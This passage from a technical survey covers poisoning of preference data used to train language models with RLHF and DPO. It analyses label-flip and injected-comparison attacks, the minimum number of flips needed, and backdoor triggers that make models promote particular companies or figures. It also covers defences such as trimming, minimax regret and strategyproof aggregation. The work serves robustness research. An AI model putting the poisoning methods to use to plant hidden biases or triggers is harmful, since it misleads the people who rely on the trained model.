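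These certificates have practical limits. Because μ depends on the most similar pair of shifts in the dataset, two nearly identical comparisons bring it close to 1, and the first test then amounts to dividing ‖g†‖ by B. Each certificate also covers only one target, while an attacker may accept any of many policies that share an undesirable behavior. Failing both tests doesn't mean that an attack exists. For policies that aren't log-linear, the effect of a flip generally depends on the current parameters, so the shifts are not a fixed list.

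Yang and colleagues ran one experiment on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset based on Reddit votes. They chose seven labels and defined the target as the policy that flipping those seven would produce. Both of their search methods found all seven labels. The policy that DPO learned from the altered labels was 0.224 away from the original policy and about 0.012 from the target. This supports the algebra, but the target was constructed to be reachable with seven flips, so the result is not evidence that altering 14% of the labels would achieve a target chosen for other reasons.

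### One flip in place of two

Different sets of flips can have the same effect. Suppose a reward model gives each of three responses, A, B and C, its own score. The fitted scores then depend on the labels only through the number of comparisons each response wins. Flipping one label that prefers A to B and one that prefers B to C takes a win from A, gives one to C, and leaves B's total unchanged. Flipping a single label that prefers A to C changes the totals in the same way, so it produces the same scores.

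Kusaka and colleagues generalise this to find the fewest label flips an attack needs. They consider a dishonest annotator who can change labels but not responses. If a linear reward model has n features and learns from N comparisons, the labels affect it only through n totals. When N is much larger than n, many sets of labels lead to the same reward function, and one of them may need far fewer flips than the set an attacker first thinks of.

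The lower bound can be calculated from any set of label changes that achieves the attacker's aim. It is the sum of the squared entries in the part of those changes that affects the totals, divided by that part's largest entry. For example, suppose there is one comparison each of A with B, B with C and A with C. Flipping the first two is written as (1, 1, 0), and the part that affects the totals is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Its squares add up to 2/3, and dividing by the largest entry, also 2/3, gives a minimum of one flip, which is correct.

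In tests on synthetic data, reductions in the number of altered comparisons became likely once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. The analysis also implies that extra features can increase the number of alterations an attack needs but not reduce it, because the attacker has to match more totals. This holds provided the reward model could already represent the attacker's target without the extra features.

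The theory assumes that the annotator can change the probability of a label by any amount and that the learner minimises its expected loss exactly. It also assumes fixed features, whereas training a language model changes them. Kusaka and colleagues derive a lower bound for changing features too, but call it conservative because it allows for features that may not exist and for training runs that happen to favour the attacker.

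### Adding comparisons

An attacker who writes new comparisons has more freedom than one who flips existing labels. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume that this attacker knows everything about the learner and can write pairs of responses with any difference in features. They bound the number of comparisons the attacker must add to bring the learned policy close to a target.

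For RLHF with one-off choices, their simplest upper bound is

(λ‖ω‖² + 2‖ω‖ × N) / 0.28,

where N is the number of existing comparisons, ω is a list of reward parameters that makes the target policy optimal, and λ is the weight of a penalty on large parameters. The 0.28 is a constant from the logistic loss. The bound grows in proportion to the existing data, so it is consistent with the idea that an attacker needs a certain share of the dataset, but it can be very loose. Suppose 550 of 1,000 labels favour A, and the attacker wants a reward gap of 1 in favour of B. With λ = 1, about 1,050 extra labels for B would be enough, while the bound is about 7,200.

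For DPO they also prove a lower bound. If the attacker may miss the target slightly, it is a little below

λ × D² / 0.28 − N,

where D is the distance between the policy parameters of the target and those of the reference model. Oddly, more existing data lowers this minimum, although genuine comparisons should normally make an attack harder. The formula in effect treats all the existing comparisons as if they helped the attacker. With λ = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, it guarantees nothing unless D exceeds about 17, a distance that could change the odds between two responses by a factor of millions. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is empty when D is small or the dataset large, but don't consider this restrictive, because an attacker's target often differs greatly from the reference model. For datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons, it seems quite restrictive unless λ is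 large.

They combine the two bounds to compare the methods, and conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model. The comparison depends partly on how each method applies its penalty. If both use the same features, then ω is τ times the difference in policy parameters. With no existing data, D cancels, and an attacker needs about 1/τ² times as many comparisons to mislead DPO as to mislead RLHF, or 100 times as many when τ is 0.1. This gap arises because the same λ applies to policy parameters in DPO and to reward parameters in RLHF, and the reward parameters are a tenth of the size in this example. A developer could remove the gap by adjusting λ for the difference in scale.

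### What experiments have found

The share of the data that an attacker must alter, called the contamination fraction, depends heavily on the attacker's aim. An attacker may want to worsen the model's judgements on all kinds of prompts, or to cause a targeted shift, such as praise for one company. An attacker may also want to plant a hidden trigger, which changes the model's behaviour only when a certain phrase or subject appears in the prompt.

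An early experiment produced a targeted shift with almost no general damage. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to get language models to mention one of six organisations or groups, such as Coca Cola or refugees, positively or negatively. They added 3,500 comparisons to SHP (1% of its size) and 2,000 to part of HH-RLHF (4.6% of that part), a public dataset about helpful and harmless replies. They then trained a reward model based on FLAN-T5 XL, a Google language model.

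| Reward model trained on | Picks the attacker's reply over the original favourite | Accuracy on ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, unaltered | 22% | 71.8% |
| HH-RLHF, 4.6% added | 88% | 71.8% |
| SHP, unaltered | 65% | 72.6% |
| SHP, 1% added | 90% | 72.7% |

The reward model trained on unaltered SHP already scored the attacker's replies higher about two-thirds of the time, possibly because another language model had written them and they read better than Reddit posts. The additions therefore raised the rate by only 25 percentage points, to 90%. On HH-RLHF they raised it by 66 points, to 88%, but this took a contamination fraction more than four times as large.

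The researchers next had a language model write 32 replies to each prompt and trained it on the reply that the reward model scored highest. In most of the experiments, one round of this doubled how often the model gave the replies the attacker wanted.

Kusaka and colleagues tested a targeted shift that uses flips alone. They reversed 5% of the labels in two datasets to make language models write longer replies, then used their theory to look for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. They trained each model with DPO. The increases in length are relative to the same model trained on the original labels:

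| Dataset and model | Increase with 5% flipped | Flips saved | Increase with fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 30% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 108% | 30% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 163% | 20% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 13% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29% | 11% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 25% | 8% | 37% |

The savings were larger on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 comparisons, than on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 74,000. This fits the theory, since the models have between 3,000 and 5,000 features. A third dataset, with fewer than 4,000 comparisons, showed no savings. However, the smaller sets of flips didn't fully preserve the effect on HH-RLHF. For Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips halved the increase in length. Some figures are also imprecise. The 163% increase, for example, has a standard error of 55 percentage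 points.

Length is an easy target because it is a simple feature of every reply, so flipped labels throughout the dataset can push the reward model in the same direction. The experiment doesn't show that flipping 5% of the labels would be enough to teach a model a complicated false preference.

For hidden triggers, Fu and colleagues altered 3% of HH-RLHF so that a short, ordinary question at the end of a prompt would make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They changed the text of the preferred replies as well as the prompts, so their attacker could do more than flip labels. They trained 22 models with DPO and measured how much more often each mentioned the chosen subject when the trigger was present, compared with the same model trained on clean data. These are some of the averages:

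| Model family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 | 6b: 2 points | 9b: 0.7 points |
| Llama-2 | 7b: 67 points | 13b: 12 points |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4b: 37 points | 14b: 82 points |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14b: 78 points | 32b: 54 points |

With the same share of altered data, the average effect ranged from almost nothing to 82 points across models, and larger models weren't consistently safer. The effect also varied by subject. Mistral's rate of mentioning Starbucks rose by 86 points, but its rate for Tesla rose by only 4. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost exactly like their clean versions. Fu and colleagues also report that the effect has a log-linear relationship with the share of altered data, and that it can extend to triggers that never appeared in training.

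A more recent experiment altered a larger share of the data but had only limited success. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs were meant to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt concerned AI. After DPO, the preference the models had learned from these pairs carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. One explanation the paper offers is that DPO rewards a gap in probability between two replies, not a high probability for the preferred one. Even if training makes the attacker's reply ten times as likely as its alternative, both may still be much less likely than some third reply.

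None of these experiments establishes the minimum number of altered comparisons needed. The attackers chose a share of the data to alter and measured the result, so they might have needed fewer comparisons if they had selected them better, as the reductions on HH-RLHF suggest. The experiments also don't show how vulnerable the largest current systems are. The biggest model that Fu and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and that model and the ones Kusaka and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier.

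### A budget of labels

An adversary who alters comparisons is limited by the number of labels they can change, whereas the limit for demonstrations was a distance between policies, such as 0.12 nats. The attacker can make all of those changes in one part of the data.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons, with 100 on each of 1,000 topics, and the labels on every topic are split 55 to 45. An attacker can flip 1% of the labels, or 1,000. Flipping one label on every topic would reverse no rankings, but flipping six labels per topic would reverse the rankings on 166 topics. Reversing a single topic therefore takes 0.006% of the dataset. As with demonstrations, choices between nearly equal options take the fewest changes to falsify, but even a topic with 100 unanimous labels takes only 51 flips, or 0.051%.

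Topics with few comparisons are even easier to attack. If a topic has only three comparisons and they split two to one, flipping one of the majority reverses the ranking. The gradient g† contains one term for each comparison that contradicts the attacker's target, so on a topic with few comparisons the attacker has few terms to outweigh. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes this kind of attack, in which flipping comparisons on one topic makes the reward model score that topic inaccurately.

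Whether such an attack shows up in the distance between policies depends on how that distance is measured. Six flips produce a divergence of about 0.007 nats within the affected topic. A worst-case divergence counts this in full, but weighting each topic by how often it appears reduces it to 0.000007 nats. Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues uses the weighted divergence, but its bound is still informative here. If each topic has its own reward gap, which the learner limits to between −1 and 1, the topic's small share of the data also reduces the constant c, to about 0.0002. The bound on the error in the gap is then 0.27, close to the actual error of 0.24.

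Real reward models share features between topics, so these counts are only a rough guide. Comparisons on related topics can counteract the altered labels, which increases the number needed to reverse the model's preferences on one topic. But altered labels on one topic can also distort the scores on another.

A count of flipped labels also ignores how implausible each flip is. A divergence is large when a demonstrator often does something that is almost impossible under the human model, but a count treats reversing a preference that everyone shares the same as reversing one that divides people evenly. In a log-linear model, the shift in the gradient caused by a flip depends only on τ and the difference in features, not on how obvious the right answer was. In their later paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang and colleagues use this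 to calculate before training which comparisons would do the most damage if flipped, without knowing which labels are false.

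## What does robustness mean here, and which methods provide it?

Researchers use "robust" for several separate properties of a reward learner, and a method that provides one of them can make another worse. They may call a learner robust because its developer calculated which comparisons would do the most damage if flipped and dropped them before training, because it plans cautiously when unsure of the reward, because it gives people no reason to lie, or because its conclusions barely change when everyone departs slightly from its model of human behavior.

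### Altered records

Robust statistics often assumes that an adversary can alter at most a fraction ε of the data, called the contamination fraction. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest contamination fraction that lets an adversary move the estimate as far as they like.

Suppose a learner has five separate estimates of the storm penalty: 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean and the median are both 10. If someone changes the 12 to 1,012, the mean rises to 210, while the median stays at 10. An adversary would have to change at least three of the five estimates to push the median outside the range from 8 to 12. One false record can move a mean arbitrarily far, however large the dataset, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, while the median's is about one half.

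A high breakdown point keeps the error bounded but doesn't remove it. Suppose the learner at the fork has unlimited records, 73% of which show the valley, and knows that someone may have altered up to 10% of them. The traveller's real share could be anything from 63% to 83%, so the storm penalty could be anywhere from 5.3 to 15.9. The learner can't tell from the records which value is right, so even the best single guess, 10.6, could be off by 5.3. More trips wouldn't help, because the number of records the adversary may alter grows in proportion to the dataset.

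Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, apply the median to imitation, where the learner copies an expert's policy without inferring a reward. The standard method, behaviour cloning, chooses the policy with the lowest average of −log P over the recorded actions. A few false actions can dominate that average, because −log P has no upper limit. The robust version works as follows:

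1. Divide the records at random into small batches.
2. In each batch, subtract a rival policy's average loss from the candidate policy's.
3. Take the median of these differences across the batches.
4. Choose the candidate whose median is lowest against its strongest rival.

Each batch may contain at most 1/(3ε) records. With 3,000 records and an ε of 10%, batches of three give 1,000 batches. The 300 false records can spoil at most 300 of them, so a large majority stay clean. The paper defines the problem for any ε below one half, but this version can't handle an ε above one third, because the limit would then be less than one record per batch.

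The guarantee assumes a finite list of policies that includes the expert's. It bounds the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. One term in the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, as it does for behaviour cloning on clean data. Another is of order ε and does not shrink with more records, and a third allows for imperfect optimisation. Liu, Tang and colleagues say the robustness adds no statistical error, which is true only of the first term. The distance itself can stay at around √ε, up to a constant factor, and √ε is 0.2 when ε is 4%.

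When up to 20% of the demonstrations for a simulated hopping robot were altered, the method performed almost as well as behaviour cloning did on clean ones. Behaviour cloning failed badly on the altered demonstrations.

### Trimming the worst-fitting comparisons

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) infer a reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories (records of behaviour over several steps). Their attacker inspects the data and may then alter both the trajectories and the labels in a share ε of the pairs.

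Trimmed maximum likelihood replaces ordinary maximum likelihood with a search for the reward and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that fit each other best. Finding the exact optimum is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting a reward to the comparisons it has kept and choosing the comparisons that this reward explains best. It stops when the likelihood barely improves. Because the attacker may also have altered the trajectories, the algorithm first filters out suspicious features and rescales the rest.

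The fork example shows a drawback of trimming. The traveller's true storm penalty is 10, and the learner drops the ten worst-fitting of its 100 trips. These are always trips over the pass, because the traveller chooses the pass less often.

| Recorded trips (valley, pass) | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 73, 27 (unaltered) | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| 63, 37 (ten valley trips relabelled) | 5.3 | 8.5 |
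| 83, 17 (ten pass trips relabelled) | 15.9 | 24.7 |

Trimming helps against one attack, but makes the estimate worse against the opposite attack and when there is no attack. The learner estimates the size of the penalty from the traveller's mistakes, and trimming discards those mistakes because they are surprising choices.

The paper's guarantees concern the value of the final policy. How much value the policy can lose depends on how well the data cover the possible trajectories:

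- If the data cover every direction of the feature space well, the loss is nearly proportional to ε.
- If they satisfy a weaker condition related to the target policy, called a low relative condition number, the loss grows with the fourth root of ε.
- If they satisfy another condition, a bounded generalised coverage ratio, it grows with the square root of ε.

Halving the bound therefore requires cutting ε to a half, a sixteenth or a quarter of its value, respectively. None of the three bounds depends on the number of comparisons, so they leave the same kind of permanent error as the example at the fork.

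The bounds also grow quickly with the length of the task. The square-root bound is proportional to H²d^(3/2), where H is the number of steps and d the number of features, while the total reward in the paper's setting is at most H√d. Ignoring the other constants, the bound is smaller than that maximum only when ε is below 1/(Hd)². For a task with ten steps and ten features, that threshold is one comparison in 10,000.

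### Trimming the most dangerous comparisons

In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues score each comparison by how much flipping its label would shift the gradient, rather than by how well it fits. The score is the same whichever response the label favours, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change it. Trim-K drops the K comparisons with the highest scores, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them smaller weights.

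The theorem bounds how far the defended gradient can be from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data. The bound is the sum of the information lost by dropping honest comparisons and the effect of any flipped comparisons that remain.

Suppose there are 100 comparisons, ten with a score of 1 and ninety with a score of 0.1, and an attacker may flip ten. Under ordinary DPO, the flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.10. After Trim-K drops the ten high scores, the flips can shift it by only 0.011. But the paper's formula adds 0.11 for the lost information, so the total bound is 0.12, which is worse than the 0.10 bound with no defence.

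The same thing happens with any set of scores, because the formula for lost information always includes the K largest scores divided by the number of comparisons, and that term alone equals the most damage an attacker could do to ordinary DPO. The real loss may be far smaller, because the dropped comparisons may agree with the rest on average, but a defender without clean labels can't check this. Yang and colleagues say that their stability theorem doesn't rank the methods.

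Their experiments are more encouraging. They flipped 30% of the 160,000 training comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K cut it to 0.064. The defence suits this attack best, and the defender knew the exact number of flips. Against an attacker who aimed for a particular policy, Trim-K reduced the divergence by only 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. All the versions compared in that test included a penalty for moving away from the reference parameters.

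The 30% figure is intended as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are. With smaller attacks, the information lost through the defence could outweigh the protection. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too low, but setting K too high makes the learner throw away more honest data.

### Caution about the reward

Even unaltered demonstrations are usually consistent with several rewards. Robustness can then mean choosing a decision that works tolerably under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as true. They propose calculating the largest loss each possible decision could cause under any reward that fits the evidence, then choosing the decision for which that loss is smallest. The larger this smallest worst-case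 loss is, the less adequate the evidence is for making the decision.

Suppose a machine has to choose a route for a traveller on a new map. The ridge road is worth 11 with a 10% chance of a storm, the forest road is worth 8 with a 3% chance, and staying at home is worth 6. The evidence leaves three possible storm penalties:

| Choice | Penalty 0 | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
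|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Forest | 8 | 7.7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Home | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

A machine that maximises the lowest value stays at home, while one that minimises the largest regret takes the forest road. If the penalty is really 10, staying at home scores 4 points less than the ridge, and the forest road scores 2.3 less. These losses result from caution, and the traveller bears them in two of the three cases.

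The cautious choice also depends heavily on the most extreme reward in the set. If the learner can't rule out a penalty of 1,000, the forest road's largest regret rises to 28, and the traveller stays at home under both rules. An adversary can therefore stop the machine from doing anything useful just by keeping one severe penalty in the set. If misleading behaviour instead removes the true reward from the set, the guarantee no longer limits the traveller's actual loss.

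Randomising can reduce the largest expected regret. Taking the ridge with probability 2/7 and the forest otherwise lowers it from 3 to 2.1. Lazzati and Metelli also recommend randomising in another example, but with the wrong proportions. One reward gives action 1 a value of 1 and action 2 a value of 0. The other gives action 1 a value of 1 − Δ and action 2 a value of 1. They suggest an equal mixture, which has an expected regret of 0.5 under the first reward. If Δ is 0.1, always taking action 1 limits the expected regret to 0.1, and the best mixture, which takes action 1 91% of the time, limits it to 0.09.

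Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates only how much more a person values one policy than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the evidence and reports the midpoint, which can't be wrong by more than half the range. In their experiment, a simulated person values three kinds of object on a road, and the learner has six pieces of evidence about her preferences. The difference could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm reports 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence could have caused an error as large as 1.64.

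The range includes zero, so the evidence didn't even show which of the two policies Alice preferred. Reporting the range helps partly because it shows when a learner should ask for more evidence before acting.

A related approach starts from a proxy, a reward that someone has written or learned as a stand-in for the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy has a known correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. They then optimise for the worst reward with that correlation. If P is the new policy's average proxy reward, the policy improves on the reference by at least

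r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

The formula measures both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy and sets the reference's average proxy reward to zero. The χ² term measures how much the two policies differ in how often they visit each state and action. Suppose a new policy has P = 1 and χ² = 2. With a correlation of 0.9, its true reward is at least 0.46 standard deviations higher than the reference's. With a correlation of 0.5, it could be 0.37 lower, so a method that chooses policies by their worst case would keep the reference policy.

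The method therefore depends on knowing r, which is difficult when nobody can observe the true reward. It also offers no protection in situations the reference policy never visits, because the correlation does not limit the true reward there.

### People with a stake in the answer

When a learner combines several people's preferences, each person may gain by misreporting their own. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines a learner as strategyproof if no labeller can raise their own expected reward by labelling according to a false reward function, whatever the other labellers do.

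One of their examples has two people and two possible answers from a machine. Suppose the first person values only humour and the second only detail. Answer A contains 0.5 units of each, and answer B contains 0.75 units of humour and no detail. If both people are honest, A has the higher total, 1 against 0.75, and each person gets 0.5. If the first person pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humour, B appears to have the higher total, so the first person gets 0.75 and the second gets nothing.

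Maximising the reward of the worst-off person doesn't prevent this. If the second person values both qualities at half strength, the learner again chooses answer A when the first person is honest. If the first person pretends to dislike detail, they appear to get nothing from A, so a learner that maximises the worst-off person's reward switches to B.

A single liar can make a group lose almost all the reward it could have had. In a case adapted from another of the paper's examples, ten people each get 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Answer B also has a third quality that nobody cares about. If the eleventh person claims to value that quality at slightly more than 10, the learner chooses B, and the total reward falls from 10 to 0.01. The paper puts the loss close to the largest possible reward, but its proof adds up rewards that its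 definition averages, so the average loss is smaller by a factor of the number of people, though it is still almost all of the available reward.

This lie works because the learner accepts a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. In comparison data, people can exaggerate by choosing more consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a reward gap of 1 between two answers prefers the better one 73% of the time, and someone with a gap of 10 prefers it 99.995% of the time. Misjudging β was fairly harmless when the learner learned from one person, because it only rescaled that person's rewards. When a learner adds up several people's rewards, scaling up one person's rewards gives that person more influence, even if they are honest and merely careful.

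### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, preventing manipulation can greatly reduce the average reward. For any strategyproof method with k people, there are problems where the method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible average reward, or about 10% with ten people.

The proof treats answers as candidates and labellers as voters. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a deterministic voting rule can produce at least three different outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, one voter must be a dictator. Suppose the dictator values answer A at 1 and B at 0.99, while nine other people value B at 1 and A at 0. The rule picks A, for a total value of 1, although B's total would have been 9.99.

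Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, which they like almost as much. That second choice is by far the best for the group, but a random dictator never picks it. The proof also covers rules that only choose between two fixed answers. These rules do badly whenever everyone prefers something else.

To get around the theorem, the paper assumes that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a box. The proposed method then works as follows:

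1. Estimate each person's reward parameters separately by maximum likelihood.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate, to allow for limited data.
3. Take the median across people for each feature.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians the confidence sets allow.

With unlimited data, only the sign of each feature's median matters, because the best policy provides as much as possible of a feature with a positive median and as little as possible of one with a negative median. Someone who wants more humour gains nothing by claiming to want it a hundred times as much, because the exaggeration doesn't change the median's sign. Claiming to want less humour could only push the median the wrong way. With limited data, estimation errors leave some room for manipulation. But if each person's comparisons cover the range of possible policies, the possible gain shrinks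 with the square root of the number of labels per person, so four times as many labels halve it.

The assumption of independent features is restrictive. It fails in the example of humour and detail, where the machine could provide more of one only by giving up some of the other.

A median also does not reflect how strongly people feel. The paper claims that the resulting loss disappears as the number of people grows, but its proof depends in effect on the median of people's preferences approaching the mean, which does not happen when the distribution is skewed. If 60% of people value a feature at 1 and 40% value it at −2, the median is 1 however many people take part, while the mean is −0.2. The machine would provide as much of the feature as possible, although people on average would be better off without it.

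Strategyproofness also protects only against people who act alone for their own benefit. A group might still gain by coordinating its lies, and a saboteur may lie even if doing so lowers their own reward.

### A small bias in everyone

The defences against altered records assume that most records are accurate. A shared bias breaks that assumption without producing any outliers. If every traveller at the fork thinks the odds of a storm are 9% instead of 10%, and so thinks reaching the town is more likely, they value the pass at 0.91 × 10 − 0.09 × 10 = 8.2. The valley is still worth 9, and with a gap of 0.8, each traveller takes the valley 69% of the time. The learner assumes odds of 10%, so it estimates a storm penalty of about 8 from each traveller instead of 10, and the median of a thousand such estimates is also about 8.

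A contamination bound can still apply here, but it doesn't help much. Changing about four trips in 100 would turn an honest 73% into 69%, so the biased records look exactly like honest ones with 4% contamination. The bound then allows for the bias as part of the error that more data cannot remove. More generally, a deviation of D nats has the same effect as altering at most a fraction √(D/2) of the actions, so even 0.0001 nats can correspond to altering 0.7% of the records.

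A learner is stable against shared biases only if small changes in behaviour lead to small changes in the inferred reward. Theorem 3 of Hong and colleagues guarantees this for log-concave models, with a bound that depends on the constant c. However, requiring log-concavity restricts the possible rewards and may exclude the true one. Observing different choices can also make a learner more stable, because some choices are less sensitive to a given bias.

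Consider again the pairs of roads that differ in their risk of a storm, where a storm costs 10 but doesn't end the trip. The learner doesn't know that everyone finds the riskier road more scenic, which adds 0.5 to its value. If the extra risk is q, the learner infers a penalty of 10 − 0.5/q:

| Extra storm risk | Safer road, predicted | Safer road, observed | Inferred penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.5% | 40% | −40 |
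| 10% | 73% | 62% | 5 |
| 50% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 9 |

The learner would wrongly infer from the low-stakes choices that people love storms, but its estimate of the penalty from the high-stakes choices would be close to the true value. In this example the improvement doesn't require more data, since with 1,000 trips the standard error of the estimated penalty is about 0.6 at a risk of 50%, much the same as at 10%. But stakes can be too high to be informative. At an extra risk of 90%, the travellers would take the riskier road less than once in 1,000 trips, so the learner could conclude little more than that the penalty is large.

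Varying the stakes also exposes the bias, because no single penalty explains all three rows. A learner that allows for a constant preference between the roads can subtract the gap in value at 10% from the gap at 50%. This cancels the effect of the scenery and gives the correct penalty, (4.5 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 10.

This works only because the bias stays constant while the risk changes. If people instead underestimated every storm risk by a tenth, the learner would infer a penalty of 9 at all three levels, and the matching results would wrongly seem to confirm that value. Lazzati and Metelli describe earlier work that narrows the set of possible rewards by observing people in several environments or observing several experts. This evidence resolves ambiguity when the learner's model of human behavior is right, but if the model is wrong in the same way everywhere, more environments can make the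 learner more certain of the wrong reward.

Trim-K would remove the high-stakes choices, because in a linear reward model a comparison's score grows with the difference in features, which here is the extra storm risk. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of all three kinds of choice, and the learner ignores the scenery. A single penalty fitted to all of them is about 7.4. If the learner first drops the third of choices with the highest scores, it loses every choice at 50%, and the estimate falls to about 4.5. Trim-K is meant to defend against flipped labels, but here it makes the learner more vulnerable to a bias that everyone shares.

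### Who may deviate, and by how much

| Meaning of robustness | Who may deviate | By how much | What the best-supported method guarantees | What it doesn't guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded error under contamination | Anyone who can alter the records | A share ε of the records, in any way | A bound on the error that shrinks with ε, given good coverage | That more data will remove the error, or that the bound will be small enough to use |
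| Low regret despite an uncertain reward | Nobody; the evidence is incomplete | The true reward may be anywhere in the candidate set | The smallest possible worst-case loss over that set | Protection if the set excludes the true reward, or good results in ordinary cases |
| Resistance to strategic reports | Each labeller, acting alone | Any false reward function | Little gain from lying, given enough labels and independently adjustable features | High average reward, or protection from groups and saboteurs |
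| Stability under small changes in behaviour | Everyone at once | A small average KL divergence from the human model | Squared error of at most (2/c) × the divergence, given representative data | A useful bound when c is tiny, or a correct reward when the bias persists |
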